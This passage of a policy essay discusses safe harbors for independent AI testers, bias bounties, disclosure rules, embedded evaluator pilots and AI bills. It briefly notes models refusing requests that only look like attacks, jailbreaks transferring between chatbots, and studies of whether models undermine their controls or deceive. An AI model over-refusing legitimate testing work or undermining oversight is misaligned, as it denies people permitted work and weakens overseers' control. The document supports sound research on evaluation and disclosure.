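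OpenAI also runs occasional private bounties on particular harms, such as biological risks, and researchers can apply to join them. None of the four programs in the table clearly invites reports that a chatbot treats people differently by race or sex.

Companies may have practical reasons for this. A security flaw is usually easy to confirm, but an apparent bias may be noise. OpenAI requires a hijacking attack to work at least half the time. A similar rule for bias would reject nearly every finding in the hiring studies, where it took thousands of résumé pairs to establish a gap of two percentage points. A different scoring rule could solve this. In 2021, Twitter ran a one-week bounty for bias in the algorithm that cropped users' photos, and scored entries partly on how many people the harm would affect. The winner received $3,500 for showing that the algorithm favored faces that looked slim,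 young and light-skinned. Twitter had published the code, though, so nobody needed an account or permission to test it.

The rules for disclosing security flaws also fit bias research poorly. In its disclosure policy, which CyberScoop describes, Anthropic asks researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. Proving bias may take thousands of prompts, rather than the one demonstration that may be enough for a security flaw. Anthropic also tells researchers not to disclose a flaw to others without notice from the company, though it says that it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

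Delaying disclosure makes sense when criminals could exploit a flaw before the company fixes it. The case for delay is weaker when a résumé screener marks down applicants for their dialect, because the flaw does harm without anyone exploiting it, and a 90-day delay could cover an entire hiring season. Applicants who know about the flaw may be able to ask for a human review.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a flaw-reporting system designed for AI. Testers would fill in a standard report that identified the system and version, explained how to reproduce the problem and described whom it might affect. Developers would run disclosure programs that accept more than security flaws and offer legal protection to people who report. A shared coordination center would pass reports to every company that might have the same problem.

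A jailbreak that works on one chatbot often works on others, and hundreds of apps may depend on the same model. A tester who finds such a flaw has to contact each company separately and may get different answers about whether it counts. A center that sends reports to all the affected companies would save that effort, but sharing an unfixed jailbreak with dozens of companies also makes a leak more likely. A leak would matter much less for a report about biased salary estimates, which would be of little use to an attacker.

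### Access by invitation

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let a few invited assessors see how they train and test their models, which no independent tester can do.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that METR's six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, get less access and narrower rights to publish (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

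Those redactions can leave out important evidence. On November 5, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, based on about 15 staff interviews and internal data. METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, but said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it considered most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Readers at least know that the evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of what it showed.

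OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in November. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays, under the protocols in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by six people to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo also obtained the right to publicly disclose the conditions and limits it worked under, a useful term for any future agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation.

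OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the partners credible and the investigations valuable but agreed that the program fell short of Altman's pledge.

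These projects do little for the kinds of testing that expose independent testers to legal risk. Apollo's and Transluce's projects concern how models behave toward their developers and overseers, and METR's report covered the speed of AI development. None tests whether ChatGPT suggests lower salaries to women or alerts the parents of a suicidal teenager. Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture comes closer, since it includes red-teaming and tests of safeguards. But such invitations protect only the people who receive them, so a reporter who ran the same prompts from a personal account would still be subject to Anthropic's ordinary terms.

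### Bills in Congress and the states

A statute could bind prosecutors and unwilling companies, which a company's promise cannot do. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress encourages companies to offer bounties and protection for security research but had not done the same for AI safety research.

The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), the broadest bipartisan AI bill of the year, would leave the gap in legal protection for outside researchers largely open. U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced it in April. Its definition of AI red-teaming includes the search for harmful outputs, but describes "structured testing in a controlled environment," which fits a company laboratory better than a volunteer testing a product through a subscription. The bill has sections on voluntary tracking of AI vulnerabilities and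 incidents, whistleblower protections against retaliation, and the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, but none of its section titles mentions a safe harbor for outside researchers.

Some of those sections could still help. A tracking system might give testers a neutral place to send reports, and Longpre and colleagues wanted the research resource to help select trusted partners. Protection from retaliation mainly helps people who work for a developer, since outside testers risk losing an account rather than a job.

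Congress has considered more direct protection for research on social media. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators first proposed in 2021, would shield researchers and journalists from some legal claims over data they collect from large platforms if they follow privacy safeguards. Congress has not passed it, and a chatbot probably wouldn't count as a platform because its users do not post to one another. But the bill shows that a safe harbor can depend on what researchers do rather than who employs them.

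The states have passed more AI laws than Congress, but these laws target developers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (August 2026) reviewed ten bills on advanced AI from seven states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten created a new offense for researchers or contained a safe harbor. The review is only indirect evidence about bias research, because it dealt with security researchers who use a powerful model to help them test other systems, not with people who test the model itself for bias.

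The same laws could still make red-teaming harder. They require large developers to plan for catastrophes, such as a cyberattack carried out by AI. California's law and others like it set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, far more than an ordinary tester could cause. But Disclose.io expects developers to respond by restricting what their models will help with, including requests that only look like attacks. This is an inference, and Disclose.io notes that companies were already refusing such requests before the bills existed. Models could also refuse testers who use them to write jailbreak prompts for other models.

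Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack more carefully, counting access to a computer only if the person lacks authorization or exceeds it, so an authorized test is not a cyberattack. The definition doesn't stop a developer from refusing to help with the test.

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The employer or its software vendor typically hires the auditor. The summary compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, using the same kind of ratio as the four-fifths rule. The law does not give outsiders a right to test the tool or examine the data behind the figures.

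Even the published summaries are scarce. Student investigators working with Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) searched 391 employers' websites and found 18. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because an employer can decide that its software falls outside the definition and publish nothing. Outsiders usually can't check that decision.

In 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act, which had not yet taken effect, with a narrower law due to apply from January 2027. The new law relies on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and human review instead of bias audits, and the attorney general enforces it. It may help rejected applicants find out that software played a part in the decision, but it gives researchers no right to test that software.

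### Objections to a safe harbor

Someone who wants instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher to get the protection of a legal safe harbor. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what the person did, which a court could examine afterward. A user who got the instructions and reported nothing would not qualify. This reply is convincing for lawsuits, but lawsuits probably deter few such users, and a refusal or a ban is a much bigger obstacle to them.

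The technical safe harbor carries more risk, because it would keep an account open while its user continued to send forbidden prompts. But the company could leave its filters on, since people testing a finished product need the guardrails to work as usual and only need their accounts to stay open. Someone posing as a researcher would mainly gain extra attempts to get past the filters. The company could limit the number of attempts or reserve the most dangerous subjects for invited specialists. Longpre and colleagues concede that these trade-offs need more evidence.

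Good faith is also hard to judge. If the company decides alone, it can call any embarrassing study malicious. HackerOne tells the two sides to seek agreement and, if they fail, to consult best practices and standards. Those hardly exist for AI, where Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed widely about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release their prompts. Motive is an especially poor test for reporters, who also want a story. An outsider could more easily apply a policy that listed specific conduct, such as leaving other users' data alone and reporting a dangerous jailbreak before publishing it. An independent party would still have to settle disputes, and HackerOne does not name one in its rules.

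The hardest objection to answer is that companies will choose friendly testers. Longpre and colleagues warn that a company could pick a very small set of partner institutions or leave out its critics. The appeals process they sketch has a related weakness, because it would check whether an account belongs to a recognized academic or research institution. Their co-author Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney suspended, might well have failed that check, and so might a newspaper reporter. Requiring a registered plan and a record of responsible disclosure, whatever the person's employer, would reduce the problem. A university or nonprofit could hold the registrations so that the company would not learn in advance which product someone planned to test.

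Funding creates a similar problem for invited assessors. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November report, although it used free access to the company's models, whereas Accenture does take payment. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. The company said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

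An evaluator who depends on a company for money or access has a reason to avoid offending it, even if the company can't veto the results. Conflict-of-interest rules can limit this, and OpenAI's protocols include disclosures and cooling-off periods. Independent testers provide a different check, because they can run the public product without asking the company and compare their findings with the invited assessors' reports.
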